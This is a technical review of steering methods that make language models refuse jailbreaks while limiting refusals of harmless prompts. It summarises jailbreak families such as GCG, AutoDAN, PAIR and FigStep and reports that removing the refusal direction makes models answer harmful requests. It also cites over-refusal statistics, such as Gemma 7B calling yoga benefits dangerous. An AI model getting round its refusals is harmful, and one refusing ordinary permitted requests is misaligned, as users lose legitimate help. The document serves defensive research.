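# Learned input-dependent steering maps for controlling refusal in language models

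## Why a fixed refusal vector harms ordinary use

Refusal steering makes a language model more likely to refuse harmful requests without retraining it. Whoever runs the model adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state while it runs. This takes little compute and works against many jailbreaks, which are harmful requests written to get an answer from a model trained to refuse them. It also makes the model refuse harmless requests, because it adds the same vector no matter what the user asks. A learned steering map instead computes a separate vector for each internal state.

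### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes an output and adds it:

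after attention: x + Attention(x and the earlier tokens)
after the MLP: that sum + MLP(that sum)

This running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, h. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, h is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The model's next word depends on the last token's point after the final layer.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in a model's activation space largely controls refusal. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the user's text. They then averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a candidate vector for every layer and token position. They tested the candidates on 32 further prompts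 of each kind and kept the one that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, with little other change.

Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful instructions, so without jailbreaks, the harmful prompts and the refused prompts are almost the same. A jailbreak, however, can get a model to answer a harmful request. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a safer definition, based on whether the model refused. Its refusal direction r is the mean activation on refused prompts minus the mean activation on answered ones.

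Fixed steering adds this vector to every activation at the chosen layer:

h → h + λr

The strength λ multiplies r, whose length is the distance between the two averages, so λ = 1 moves an activation by exactly that distance. Many papers first rescale r to length one, which makes strengths hard to compare across models. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used a strength of 100 on Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 on Llama 3 8B.

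In 2024, Arditi and colleagues added r at every token position in 13 chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and gave them harmless instructions from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests. The models refused. Gemma 7B, asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous. This was evidence that the direction controls refusal, but it also means that deploying the vector as a defence would make a model refuse harmless requests.

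### The same push for every prompt

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. They average (1, 2) on prompts the model answers and (5, 2) on prompts it refuses, so r = (4, 0). The rest of the model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 4. The model receives three prompts and, without steering, answers all of them.

| Prompt | h | h + r | Fixed steering causes refusal when |
|---|---|---|---|
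| Harmless and plain: benefits of yoga | (1, 2) | (5, 2) | λ > 0.75 |
| Harmless but alarming: how to kill a Python process | (3, 1) | (7, 1) | λ > 0.25 |
| Jailbreak | (2, 6) | (6, 6) | λ > 0.5 |

At λ = 1, every point moves four units to the right and the model refuses all three prompts. At λ = 0.6, the model answers the yoga question but still refuses the Python question. The Python question started closer to the refusal line than the jailbreak did, so any strength that makes the model refuse the jailbreak also makes it refuse the Python question.

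Whatever the values of λ and r, fixed steering leaves the difference between any two activations unchanged: (h₁ + λr) − (h₂ + λr) = h₁ − h₂. If the later layers refuse whenever some weighted sum w·h exceeds a threshold t, steering changes the condition to w·h > t − λ(w·r), which lowers the threshold equally for every prompt. Real models are not linear after the steered layer, so adding the same vector can affect prompts differently, but nothing in the method makes those differences favour benign prompts.

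Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how a steering vector takes effect inside a model. In three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, roughly a tenth of the connections between components were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. Attention scores which earlier tokens to read and fetches values from them. Freezing all the scores at their unsteered settings reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average, while freezing the values reduced it by 64%. Much of what the values carry is the same for every prompt except in scale, because each attention head multiplies the steering vector by its own fixed weights and passes on the product. In one head of Gemma 2 2B, that product points towards words like "forbidden", and it is added to a question about yoga as well as to one about bombs. Removing this constant part alone reduced the steering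 effect by 47%.

A fixed refusal vector can harm an answer even when the model doesn't refuse. Adding the vector to the residual stream changes everything that later layers compute from that stream, including the attention scores the model needs for, say, a maths problem. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studied a related technique that adds a vector inside the attention-score computation. The technique shifted attention away from the few tokens the model relied on, and stronger steering shifted it further. This result does not cover refusal steering in the residual stream. If the same shift occurs there, the frozen-score experiment suggests that it contributes very little to refusal.

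*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions made models refuse more of the prompts they would otherwise accept. The increase was largest in Llama models, moderate in Qwen and smallest in Gemma.

### Refining the vector

One fix is to look for a better vector while still applying the same one to every prompt. This is done on the assumption that the refusal vector r is a mixture, and that part of it responds to prompts that only look harmful.

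In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the part of refusal triggered by harmless prompts that sound harmful. They computed a second vector w, the mean activation on such prompts minus the mean on ordinary harmless ones. Removing w from Llama 2 7B made it answer all the harmful-sounding prompts, but also raised its compliance with harmful ones from 2.3% to 46.1%. Because w overlapped with the refusal vector r, they subtracted the component of w along r and removed only the remainder. The model then answered 65.6% of the harmful-sounding prompts, compared with 14.8% before any intervention, and complied with 3.1% of the harmful ones.

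The *Surgical* method removes false refusals from a model. To adapt it for steering, one subtracts the false-refusal component from r and adds the remainder to the activations. The remainder is still one vector for all prompts. In the two-number model, any vector that makes the model refuse the jailbreak must push it more than 2 to the right, and the same push carries the Python question over the line, which it crosses at 1. Sheng and colleagues plotted a real model's activations under the *Surgical* method and found that the activations of benign prompts still moved a long way.

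Joad and colleagues give a broader reason to doubt that a different fixed vector would work better. They computed eleven refusal directions from different kinds of refusal, such as hate speech, requests for professional advice and questions with missing information. Some pairs of directions were close to perpendicular, yet all eleven had nearly the same effect when used for steering. Each one raised refusals of harmful and benign prompts together, and the share of prompts handled correctly stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% on a balanced test where refusing everything scores 50%. The directions did differ in how the models worded their refusals. The steering in these tests was strong enough to hide small differences between directions, and the three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

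Adding several directions at once does not help much either. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that for safety refusals one direction does nearly all that two, three or five can do, and that quite different single directions work about equally well. (Refusals that a prompt demands for any topic are another matter: five dimensions did not capture them.)

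### Switching the vector on and off

The other repair leaves r alone and applies it only to some prompts. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced the best-known version, CAST:

h → h + λ g(h) r, where g(h) is 1 if the prompt looks harmful and 0 otherwise

The test for "looks harmful" uses a second vector, the condition vector c. Lee and colleagues built it from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many Alpaca instructions. They averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens, centred the averages, and took the direction along which they varied most. At run time, CAST projects h onto c, applies a tanh to the projection, and computes the cosine similarity between h and the result, which indicates how closely h aligns with c. It then compares the similarity with a threshold θ to decide whether to steer. A grid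 search picks the layer, the threshold, and whether steering turns on above or below it, so as to best separate the two training sets. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search picked layer 7 and turned steering on when the similarity was below 0.048.

On that model, refusals of unseen harmful prompts rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of unseen Alpaca prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Conditioning works when the benign prompts are plain. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it tests the same steering with and without a detector in front of it. Jailbreaks succeeded equally often either way. The model refused 86% of harmless but alarming prompts without the detector and 12% with it, which is also the unsteered model's rate.

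However, that detector had trained on prompts of the same kind. The gated model refused 46.3% of a harder set from another source. Any switch has this weakness, because it steers at full strength when it mistakes a benign prompt for a harmful one and not at all when it misses a jailbreak. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) found in *PatchBench* that CAST barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's general-knowledge score but made it refuse about a quarter of the benign prompts closest to a harmful one.

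CAST's standard implementation runs the check once, while the model processes the prompt, as *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes. A false positive therefore affects the entire reply. But making the trigger stricter can prevent steering altogether. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that this often happened in experiments on reducing toxic text, and raising λ doesn't help when no steering is applied.

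### What a steering map has to do

Fixed steering and CAST are both special cases of one formula:

h → h + λ s(h)

Here s is a function that takes an activation h and returns a steering vector. Fixed steering sets s(h) = r for every h. CAST sets s(h) = g(h) r, where the gate g sets the size of the steering vector. If s can be any function, the gate can take values between 0 and 1, and the steering vector can change in direction as well as size.

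Sheng and colleagues state two demands on s, and AlphaSteer learns a matrix to meet them:

- on benign prompts, s(h) ≈ 0
- on harmful prompts, s(h) ≈ r

In the two-number model, the second number separates the jailbreak from the benign prompts, so let s(h) = r × (second number − 1)/5. The jailbreak at (2, 6) gets exactly r, the yoga question at (1, 2) gets a fifth of r, and the Python question at (3, 1) gets nothing at any strength. Because λ multiplies each push, the model refuses the jailbreak once λ passes 0.5 and starts refusing the yoga question once λ passes 3.75. Any λ between those values separates the jailbreak from both benign prompts, whereas no strength of fixed steering separated it from the Python question. The upper limit rises as the remaining push on benign prompts gets smaller.

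All this assumes that h contains the information the map needs, even when a jailbreak gets the model to answer. Evidence suggests it often does. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), separated a direction for harmfulness from the direction for refusal and found that activations can still represent a request as harmful under jailbreaks that suppress refusal.

### Measures and test sets

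The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, and the defence success rate is the share that do not. Over-refusal is when a model refuses benign prompts, and it is usually reported as the percentage refused.

To decide whether a reply is a refusal or a harmful answer, older studies search it for phrases like "I'm sorry", and newer ones mostly use another model as a judge. Both methods can misclassify replies when steering makes the text incoherent. Bosco and Srinivasan recorded a 100% attack success rate for CAST on the model Falcon-Mamba, but only 9.5% of the replies to harmful prompts were coherent. The rest were repetitive text that the judge had scored as compliance.

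Five test sets recur in this literature:

- XSTest: harmless requests worded to sound harmful, for measuring over-refusal.
- OR-Bench: a larger over-refusal set, whose "Hard" subset trips even strong models.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on general knowledge.
- GSM8K: school-level mathematics problems in words.
- HarmBench: harmful requests, with a classifier that decides whether an attack succeeded.

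Evaluating how steering affects ordinary use requires both over-refusal and capability tests, since their results can differ. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), several steering methods raised refusals of benign prompts by 10 to 18 percentage points, while MMLU and GSM8K scores hardly changed.

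## Choosing what varies with the input: the size of the push, its direction, or both

A steering map can change the size of its push from prompt to prompt, the direction, or both. A more flexible map can tell apart prompts that a simpler one treats alike, but it has more numbers to fit. Three forms cover most published maps:

- a fixed direction with a variable size: s(h) = g(h) r
- an affine map: s(h) = Ah + b, where A is a matrix and b a vector
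- a nonlinear function, usually a small neural network

The table gives their sizes for activations of 4,096 numbers and includes fixed steering for comparison. In the low-rank row, the matrix A is the product of two matrices, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096.

| Form | Numbers in the map | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering | 4,096 | Same push for every prompt |
| Linear gate and vector, (w·h + w₀) r | 8,193 | Pushes only along one line |
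| Affine map, A of rank 16 | 135,168 | Only 16 directions can vary |
| Affine map, full A | 16,781,312 | Cannot vanish on two groups and act on prompts midway between them |
| Network with 256 hidden units | 2,101,504 | Unpredictable away from its training data |

### A fixed direction with a variable size

The simplest gate needs no training. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, proposed one called MARS for models that read images as well as text. They computed r from text alone, using up to 100 harmful instructions the model refused and 100 harmless ones it accepted, and rescaled it to a vector u of length one. MARS then treats each new activation as follows:

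1. Subtract a neutral activation m, the average over 128 images of random colours.
2. Project the result onto u, which gives p = u·(h − m).
3. If p is zero or negative, leave the activation alone.
4. If p is positive, push along u. The length of the push is the distance from the activation to the nearer of two averages, one for accepted prompts and one for refused prompts.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to a rectified projection, max(0, p) u, which would push harder as p grows. Step 4 replaces that length with the distance, so p only determines whether the push is applied, and even a prompt barely on the refusal side gets a full push.

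When Qwen3-VL 8B was asked to caption images, MARS raised its refusal rate from 14.2% to 78.5% on unsafe images and from 0.1% to 2.2% on safe ones. The subtraction in step 1 did the most to prevent refusals of safe images. Without it, Molmo2 8B refused 99.2% of them instead of 7.3%. Removing the rectifier left InternVL 3.5's refusal rates unchanged but lowered its score on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, by about two percentage points. MARS harmed one of the five models, Qwen3.5 9B, whose MMMU-Pro score fell from 35.6% to 24.5%. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this drop to over-refusal.

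In the two-number model from the previous section, if m is the average on answered prompts, (1, 2), the yoga question is exactly at m and gets no push. The Python question and the jailbreak both project positively, and MARS pushes both over the refusal line, to 5.2 and 6.1. The gate depends only on the position along r and does not use the second number, which is what separates these two prompts.

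Real activations can have the same problem. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answers and measures where their activations lie along two directions. The refusal direction is the mean activation on refused harmful prompts minus the mean on answered harmful prompts. The harmfulness direction is the mean on answered benign prompts minus the mean on answered harmful prompts, so a higher value means a safer prompt.

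| Prompts the model answers | Average position along refusal | Average position along harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string | −26 | −17 |
| Six other jailbreak methods | −64 to −75 | −13 to −26 |
| Harmless but alarming (two sets) | −41 and −46 | +18 and +15 |
| Ordinary instructions | −51 | +6 |

The benign averages along the refusal direction fall between the average for GCG and those for the other attacks, so no single cut-off separates benign prompts from jailbreaks. Along the harmfulness direction, every attack average is negative and every benign average is positive.

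AdaSteer fits two straight lines to such positions. For the first, Zhao and colleagues measured how strong a push each harmful prompt that the model answers needed before the model refused, and found that prompts further from refusal needed a stronger push. MARS has the opposite slope because it does not change activations on the compliance side. Part of the difference comes from how each method defines r. MARS contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones, so its r also measures harmfulness, whereas AdaSteer contrasts two groups of harmful prompts.

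The second line sets a push towards compliance, which grows as a prompt looks safer. Without this push, Llama 3.1 complied with 74.4% of harmless but alarming prompts instead of 97.8%, while the defence success rate hardly changed (91.6% against 91.9%). Both pushes lie along the refusal direction, because the compliance vector is the harmfulness direction projected onto it. AdaSteer is therefore a fixed-direction map, s(h) = g(h) r, whose gate g(h) is a weighted sum of two projections plus a constant and can be negative.

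Fitting therefore extends the MARS rule with a choice of which directions to read, and a slope and a zero point for each. The result depends on the prompts used for fitting. When D'Incà and colleagues ran AdaSteer, a text method, on the image-captioning test, Qwen3-VL's refusals of unsafe images rose only from 14.2% to 18.6%.

Another size rule moves every activation to the same position along r. If that position is k, the push is (k − u·h) u, so activations that start further from k get a larger push. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls a method standardised if a strength of 1 produces refusal and 0 prevents it, whatever the prompt. Adding a fixed vector doesn't meet this standard, and the paper's affine method comes closer. A defence would still need a gate, because a standardised push makes the model refuse benign prompts as reliably as harmful ones.

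A gate that reads the whole activation has one weight per dimension and a constant, which makes 4,097 numbers to fit. If there are 4,097 or fewer training activations, it can generally match any targets exactly, including random ones, so a perfect fit to 200 prompts is not evidence that the gate works. AdaSteer avoids this problem by reading only two averaged directions, which leaves two slopes and two constants to fit. The usual alternative is to penalize large weights.

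### Affine maps

Multiplying a fixed vector by a linear gate gives an affine map whose matrix has rank one. The map that solved the two-number model, r × (second number − 1)/5, is an example. Raising the rank lets the direction vary with the input, because each feature the matrix uses can contribute its own push.

An affine map sends the midpoint of two inputs to the average of their outputs, so if its push is zero at two points, it is zero everywhere on the line through them. If the two-number model also receives a harmless prompt at (1, 11), any affine map that pushes neither this prompt nor the yoga question at (1, 2) must have a push proportional to the first number minus 1. Any such map pushes the Python question exactly twice as hard as the jailbreak. Real activations have 4,096 numbers, which gives the map far more freedom. AlphaSteer uses that freedom to fit a matrix that produces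 almost no push on benign prompts.

A full matrix has 16.8 million numbers, but in plain least squares it needs only about as many activations as a gate that takes all of h as input. Each of the matrix's 4,096 outputs has its own 4,097 numbers to fit, and all the outputs are fitted to the same activations. With too few activations, a badly fitted gate gets the size of the push wrong but still pushes along r, while a badly fitted matrix can also push benign prompts in directions that have nothing to do with refusal.

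A low-rank matrix limits that damage. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), which steers the language a model answers in, adds a trained low-rank correction to a fixed steering vector so that it can learn from few examples. One of the correction's two thin matrices starts at zero, so training begins from fixed steering and departs from it only where doing so fits the data better.

Affine maps can also match the spread of two groups of activations, which adding a single vector cannot change. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists this among their uses, along with editing the facts a model associates with an entity and transferring a steering vector from one model to another.

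### Nonlinear functions

Three rectified units are enough to handle the extra prompt at (1, 11). Writing y for the second number, let

g(h) = [max(0, y − 2) − 2 max(0, y − 6) + max(0, y − 10)] / 4

This gate is 1 at the jailbreak and 0 at all three benign prompts. The direction is still r, so a nonlinear gate can be used with a fixed direction. Small trained networks often have this structure, while optimal-transport maps usually let the direction vary too.

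A nonlinear map needs training examples from each separate group of prompts, so the amount of data required depends on the number of groups and can't be calculated from the map's parameter count. The map still produces a push for a prompt unlike any in training, even though the training data give little evidence about the right direction. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) addresses this by setting the direction and size separately. Its map computes a direction for each prompt and rescales it to length one. One factor then shrinks the push for activations that already align with the desired behaviour, and a gate weakens the push or switches it off where the training data offer little support.

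### Whether the direction has to vary

A theoretical result supports using one direction. *Representation Surgery* (2024) shows that the best affine map, in the least-squares sense, for giving one group of activations the mean of another is a translation by the difference between the means, with no matrix. However, the proof assumes that the map is applied only to the group to be moved, which amounts to having a perfect gate. It also covers only the activations themselves, not how the model's later layers respond to them.

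The October 2026 study by Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested the response directly. They worked with Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B and two kinds of refusal:

- Safety refusal, from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.
- General refusal, from 200 pairs in which a refusal and a helpful answer follow the same harmless question.

They extracted one, two, three or five directions from each set, using three standard methods. They then tried to cause refusal by adding the directions to activations, and to prevent it by removing each activation's component along them. They counted an attempt as a success only if the output was coherent and showed the intended behaviour.

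One direction was enough for safety refusal, but five were not enough for general refusal. The problem was in removing the five directions, which left general refusals largely in place in Llama. In Qwen, removing them changed the refusals but also damaged the text.

A refusal defence adds a push, so the failure to remove general refusal is only indirectly relevant to it. In the half of the study that added directions, Wang, Miehling and colleagues chose one set of strengths on validation prompts and used it for every test prompt. Five directions at fixed strengths sum to one fixed vector, so this half compared fixed vectors with each other and did not test a direction that changes with the input. It also used only harmless questions, so it did not test jailbreaks.

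Joad and colleagues found a similar split between adding and removing directions. Adding any of their eleven refusal directions had nearly the same effect, but the effect of removing one depended heavily on which one it was. In Gemma 2 9B, removing any one of the eleven made the model answer at most 14.1% of the harmful prompts it had refused, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories made it answer 81.1%.

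AdaSteer, which steers only along the refusal direction, provides the missing evidence on jailbreaks. Its average defence success rate over seven text attacks ranged from 85.9% to 91.9% across three models. A fixed direction was therefore enough for those attacks when the gate used the right signals.

The main evidence on the other side comes from models that read images. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, built a defence called MoRAS, which moves each activation towards a refusal prototype q, the average activation at the start of the model's responses to harmful text prompts:

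h → h + ρ(q − h)

The risk score ρ, between 0 and 1, comes from a separate run. The model describes the image in a sentence, receives the request again with that description and a safety instruction, and generates three tokens. The more these tokens resemble the start of a refusal, the higher ρ is.

To test the query-specific direction, Park and colleagues replaced q − h with a global vector, q minus the average on safe text prompts, and kept the same risk score. They ran both versions on LLaVA-1.5 7B against five sets of image jailbreaks, with two sources of harmful prompts for q. They report that, at layer 14 of 32, the query-specific vector cut the average attack success rate from 36.6% to 13.1%. The ten individual rates in their table average 29.2% and 10.5%, so the reported averages are too high, but the rate falls by nearly two thirds either way.

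On FigStep, which hides the harmful instruction as text inside an image, attack success fell from about 57% to 13%, but it fell by less than three percentage points on two of the other test sets.

This result need not conflict with one-direction control, because the query-specific vector changes more than the direction. Writing n for the average on safe text prompts, it splits into two parts:

q − h = (q − n) + (n − h)

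The first part is the global vector. The second part cancels whatever distinguishes this prompt from an average safe text prompt. At ρ = 1, MoRAS replaces the activation with q, which erases the request. Refusing doesn't require the details of a request, so erasing them is an effective way to cause refusal, but its success shows little about how many directions control refusal.

The second part also usually makes the push larger. Wang, Miehling and colleagues searched for a strength that worked, whereas the global vector in the MoRAS comparison never had a strength above 1. A stronger global push might have narrowed the gap.

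Images are another possible cause. D'Incà and colleagues found that image prompts share a large component, unrelated to safety, that shifts their activations away from those of text. A global vector computed from text therefore starts from the wrong point for every image prompt. Replacing n with an average over image prompts would correct this shared shift with a single fixed vector, but the comparison did not include this version.

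MoRAS also shows that a steering method with a flexible direction still needs a gate. When the risk score ρ was fixed at 0.75 for every prompt, LLaVA's accuracy on science questions fell from 69.5% to 3.0%. It stayed at 69.5% when ρ varied with the prompt.

The case for varying the direction is stronger outside refusal, perhaps because one refusal can serve for almost any harmful request, while a truthful answer depends on the question. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) grouped the activations of truthful and untruthful answers into two to six clusters each, paired the clusters, and used the vector between each pair as a possible push. At run time it picks the vector that best suits the current activation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this improved a combined score for truth and informativeness by 9.9% on average over the best fixed method.

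### A rule for choosing

Two tests on held-out prompts can settle the choice, one for the direction and one for the gate.

To test whether the direction needs to vary, one can add λr to every jailbreak without a gate and raise λ. If the model starts refusing coherently, r can stay fixed. If some attacks still succeed at every λ that leaves the text readable, it helps to check first whether they come from a kind of input whose activations are shifted, such as images, and to recompute r or the gate's zero point for it. The direction needs to vary only if that fails, or if different requests need differently worded refusals.

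The choice of gate depends on whether a linear reading of h separates jailbreaks from harmless but alarming prompts. One or two averaged directions are a good first test, and the whole activation is suitable only with a penalty or several thousand training activations. If no linear reading separates the two kinds of prompt, a small network can serve as the gate, with r still as the direction.

If the direction has to vary, a low-rank correction to r is a good first choice. A full matrix needs either thousands of varied activations or a strong constraint on its effect on benign prompts, and a nonlinear direction needs examples from every group of prompts it will be applied to.

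## Collecting the training activations: prompts, layers and token positions

Anyone who fits a steering map needs activations from the model to be steered, taken while it reads benign and harmful prompts. The map's behaviour on other prompts depends on which prompts, layers and tokens went into that collection. To train AlphaSteer, the affine map with almost no push on benign prompts, Sheng and colleagues used three sets:

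| Purpose | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Computing r | 720 harmful prompts from four public sets, sorted into refused and answered |
| Keeping the push near zero | 10,000 Alpaca instructions, 4,000 prompts from Coconot (a set about when models should comply) and 900 mathematics problems |
| Fitting the push | 2,000 harmful prompts: the same 720, 280 from WildGuardMix and 1,000 jailbreaks from JailBreakV-28K |

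They give the benign total as 14,000, although the parts add up to 14,900.

### Benign prompts that cover real use

The fit makes the push vanish only on the kinds of request in the benign set, so the push can be large on other harmless requests. In the two-number model, the map s(h) = r × (second number − 1)/5 separated the jailbreak from the yoga and Python questions. Neither of those benign training prompts had a large second number, so the map could use a large one as a sign of harm. A mathematics problem at (1, 7) would then get a push of 1.2 times r, more than the jailbreak gets, and at λ = 1 the model would refuse it.

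CAST, whose detector has only Alpaca instructions as benign examples, failed in this way when Sheng and colleagues ran it on three models. All three scored 0% on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81% and 45%. On that model, most mathematics problems fell on the harmful side of CAST's threshold. Sheng and colleagues developed a competing method, however, and Canesse and colleagues found that CAST barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's general-knowledge score, so the failure may depend on the detector's setup.

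Leaving a topic out of the benign training set does not always make a model refuse prompts about it. When Sheng and colleagues removed all the mathematics from AlphaSteer's benign set, Llama still scored 84% on GSM8K. Of the three models, Qwen2.5 7B had the largest drop, from 95% to 91%. To explain this, they measured how much of a mathematics activation's squared length lies along the main directions of the benign training activations. The share was 97% with mathematics in the set and 92% without it, so the other prompts covered most of what mathematics activations contain.

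Cutting the number of benign prompts did more damage. With 3,000 instead of 14,000, Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 91.2% to 58%, and its MATH500 score fell from 46% to 37%. The 3,000 activations can span at most 3,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, so at least 1,096 dimensions have no benign data. With only 1,000 benign prompts, the average defence success rate rose from 91.9% to 99.7% while benign performance fell further, so choosing by defence rate alone would have selected the worst training set.

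The benign set should include harmless prompts that sound dangerous. If words like "kill" occur only in the harmful prompts, a map can fit the data by steering whenever they appear. For testing, Canesse and colleagues have a language model write ten such benign prompts for each harmful one: five with the same structure and five that reuse its harmful words. This method could also supply training data, provided the test prompts come from another source. Otherwise, the test can overstate how well the map works. Bosco and Srinivasan's detector, for example, did much worse on a harder set from another source.

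Even a varied benign set can differ from what users type. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal state, including a linear probe trained on 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts. They set its threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On ToxicChat, which holds real users' prompts, the same threshold flagged 12% to 20% of the benign ones, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead brought false alarms back to about 5%, but on Vicuna 7B it cut the average detection rate over twelve attack families from 76.5% to 40.3%. A steering map's gate has much the same function as the probe, so a λ tuned on curated prompts is likely to look safer than it is.

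### Sorting harmful prompts by what the model did

Many prompts in jailbreak collections don't work on a given model. Canesse and colleagues ran 15,314 of them through eight open models, and a safety classifier counted only 6,380 of the 122,512 replies, about 5%, as harmful answers. The prompts that worked also differed between models. In the final set of 400, which the researchers checked by hand, 241 prompts had worked on only one model and 68 on two or more. The prompts therefore have to be sorted using replies from the model that the map will steer.

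Skipping this step harms both r and the map. If every harmful prompt counts as refused, the refused average includes activations from successful jailbreaks, which shift it towards the answered average. And if the model already refuses nearly all the harmful training prompts, the map learns to steer activations that don't need steering, while those from jailbreaks may lie elsewhere.

The labels also have to be accurate. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared phrase matching and a safety classifier with human labels on 50 replies from a reasoning model. Phrase matching identified 36% of the refusals, and the classifier identified 84%. Ordinary chat models refuse in more standard words, so phrase matching probably misses fewer of their refusals.

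The effect on r is easy to work out. If a share m of the prompts labelled "answered" were really refused, and the errors are random, then

measured direction = (1 − m) r

Suppose a model refuses 900 prompts and answers 100. If phrase matching catches only 36% of the refusals, it labels the other 576 as answered. The mislabelled share of the answered group, m, is then 576/676, or 85%, and the measured vector has only 15% of the length it would have with correct labels. Rescaling restores the length but also magnifies the sampling noise. The errors are also unlikely to be random. Phrase matching misses refusals with unusual wording, so the vector tilts towards whatever distinguishes stock apologies from other refusals.

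### Holding out whole attack families

An attack family is a set of jailbreaks that one method produces. A random split puts prompts from every family in both training and test data, so a good score may only show that the map works on those methods. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) uses a stricter procedure, which keeps one family out of both training and validation, tests on that family, and repeats this for each family. Keeping the family out of validation matters because people use validation data to choose λ and the layers. The paper's detector, built for attacks that extract a model's hidden instructions, caught 99.98% of prompts from unseen families on average. Those attacks all have the same goal, which may make transfer easier than it is for jailbreaks.

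Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, tested how well AlphaSteer transfers. They trained it for a Mistral 7B model on a growing set of families and attacked the model with GCG, the optimised-string attack, and five other families:

- AutoDAN evolves long prompts with a genetic algorithm.
- GPTFuzz mutates human-written templates.
- PAIR and TAP have another language model rewrite the request until it works.
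- FewShot has a model write new attack prompts from examples of earlier ones.

The StrongReject scores below measure how harmful and specific each reply is, from 0 to 100. Lower is better. Italics mark families absent from training.

| Training families | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.34 | 74.67 | 51.34 | 62.86 | 65.49 | 40.59 |
| GCG | 8.78 | *35.78* | *27.13* | *38.47* | *41.26* | *18.80* |
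| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.12 | 1.89 | *24.39* | *37.45* | *38.38* | *16.67* |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.43 | 1.52 | 4.21 | *35.66* | *36.72* | *16.38* |
| All six | 8.22 | 1.84 | 3.40 | 7.77 | 7.20 | 6.75 |

When trained on GCG alone, AlphaSteer averaged 32.29 on the five unseen attack families, compared with 58.99 without a defence. This is a 45% reduction in harm, compared with 86% on GCG. When trained on three families, it still averaged 29.58 on the unseen ones.

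The two averages cover different attack families, so the improvement is hard to interpret. PAIR, TAP and FewShot were not in the training data for the first three runs. Their average was 56.31 without a defence, 32.84 after training on one family, 30.83 after two and 29.59 after three. Adding the second and third families therefore lowered the average by about 3 points, and adding PAIR, TAP and FewShot lowered it by another 22, to 7.24.

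The test used one model and added the families in one order. The table also has no over-refusal figures, so we can't tell whether a larger steering strength λ would have closed the gap without too much over-refusal. Strength can greatly affect transfer. Sheng and colleagues separately tested AlphaSteer on Llama 3.1 8B against an unseen attack that scrambles the order of characters. AlphaSteer stopped 2% of these attacks at λ = 0.4 and 99% at λ = 0.5.

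Chen and colleagues' paper mainly compares AlphaSteer with their own network trained without jailbreaks. The AlphaSteer scores in that comparison are those in the last row, which come from a map trained on every attack in the test.

Sheng and colleagues report far better transfer, with average defence success rates of 92% to 98% on seven families that they say were absent from training. Their harmful set was more varied than a single family, and they counted refusals instead of grading harm, so both results can be right. Leakage is also possible, because half of their harmful prompts came from the collection that Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *JailBreakV*, which includes GCG prompts and requests set in 78 templates from the internet. The collection labels both "Template", so the label alone can't separate GCG prompts from the rest.

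Sheng and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between training and test prompts and found very little. This check would expose a reused template, but two GCG prompts can have entirely different strings and still belong to the same attack family. It is safer to trace each training prompt to the method that produced it. Closely related methods should also stay on the same side of the train-test split, because training on TAP and testing on PAIR gives only weak evidence about performance on new attacks.

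The underlying requests also need to be split between training and test sets. Tehabsim and colleagues found that all the published prompts for one suffix attack contained the same harmful request, so a detector trained on them could have detected the request rather than the attack. To rule this out, they built 850 new prompts with different requests.

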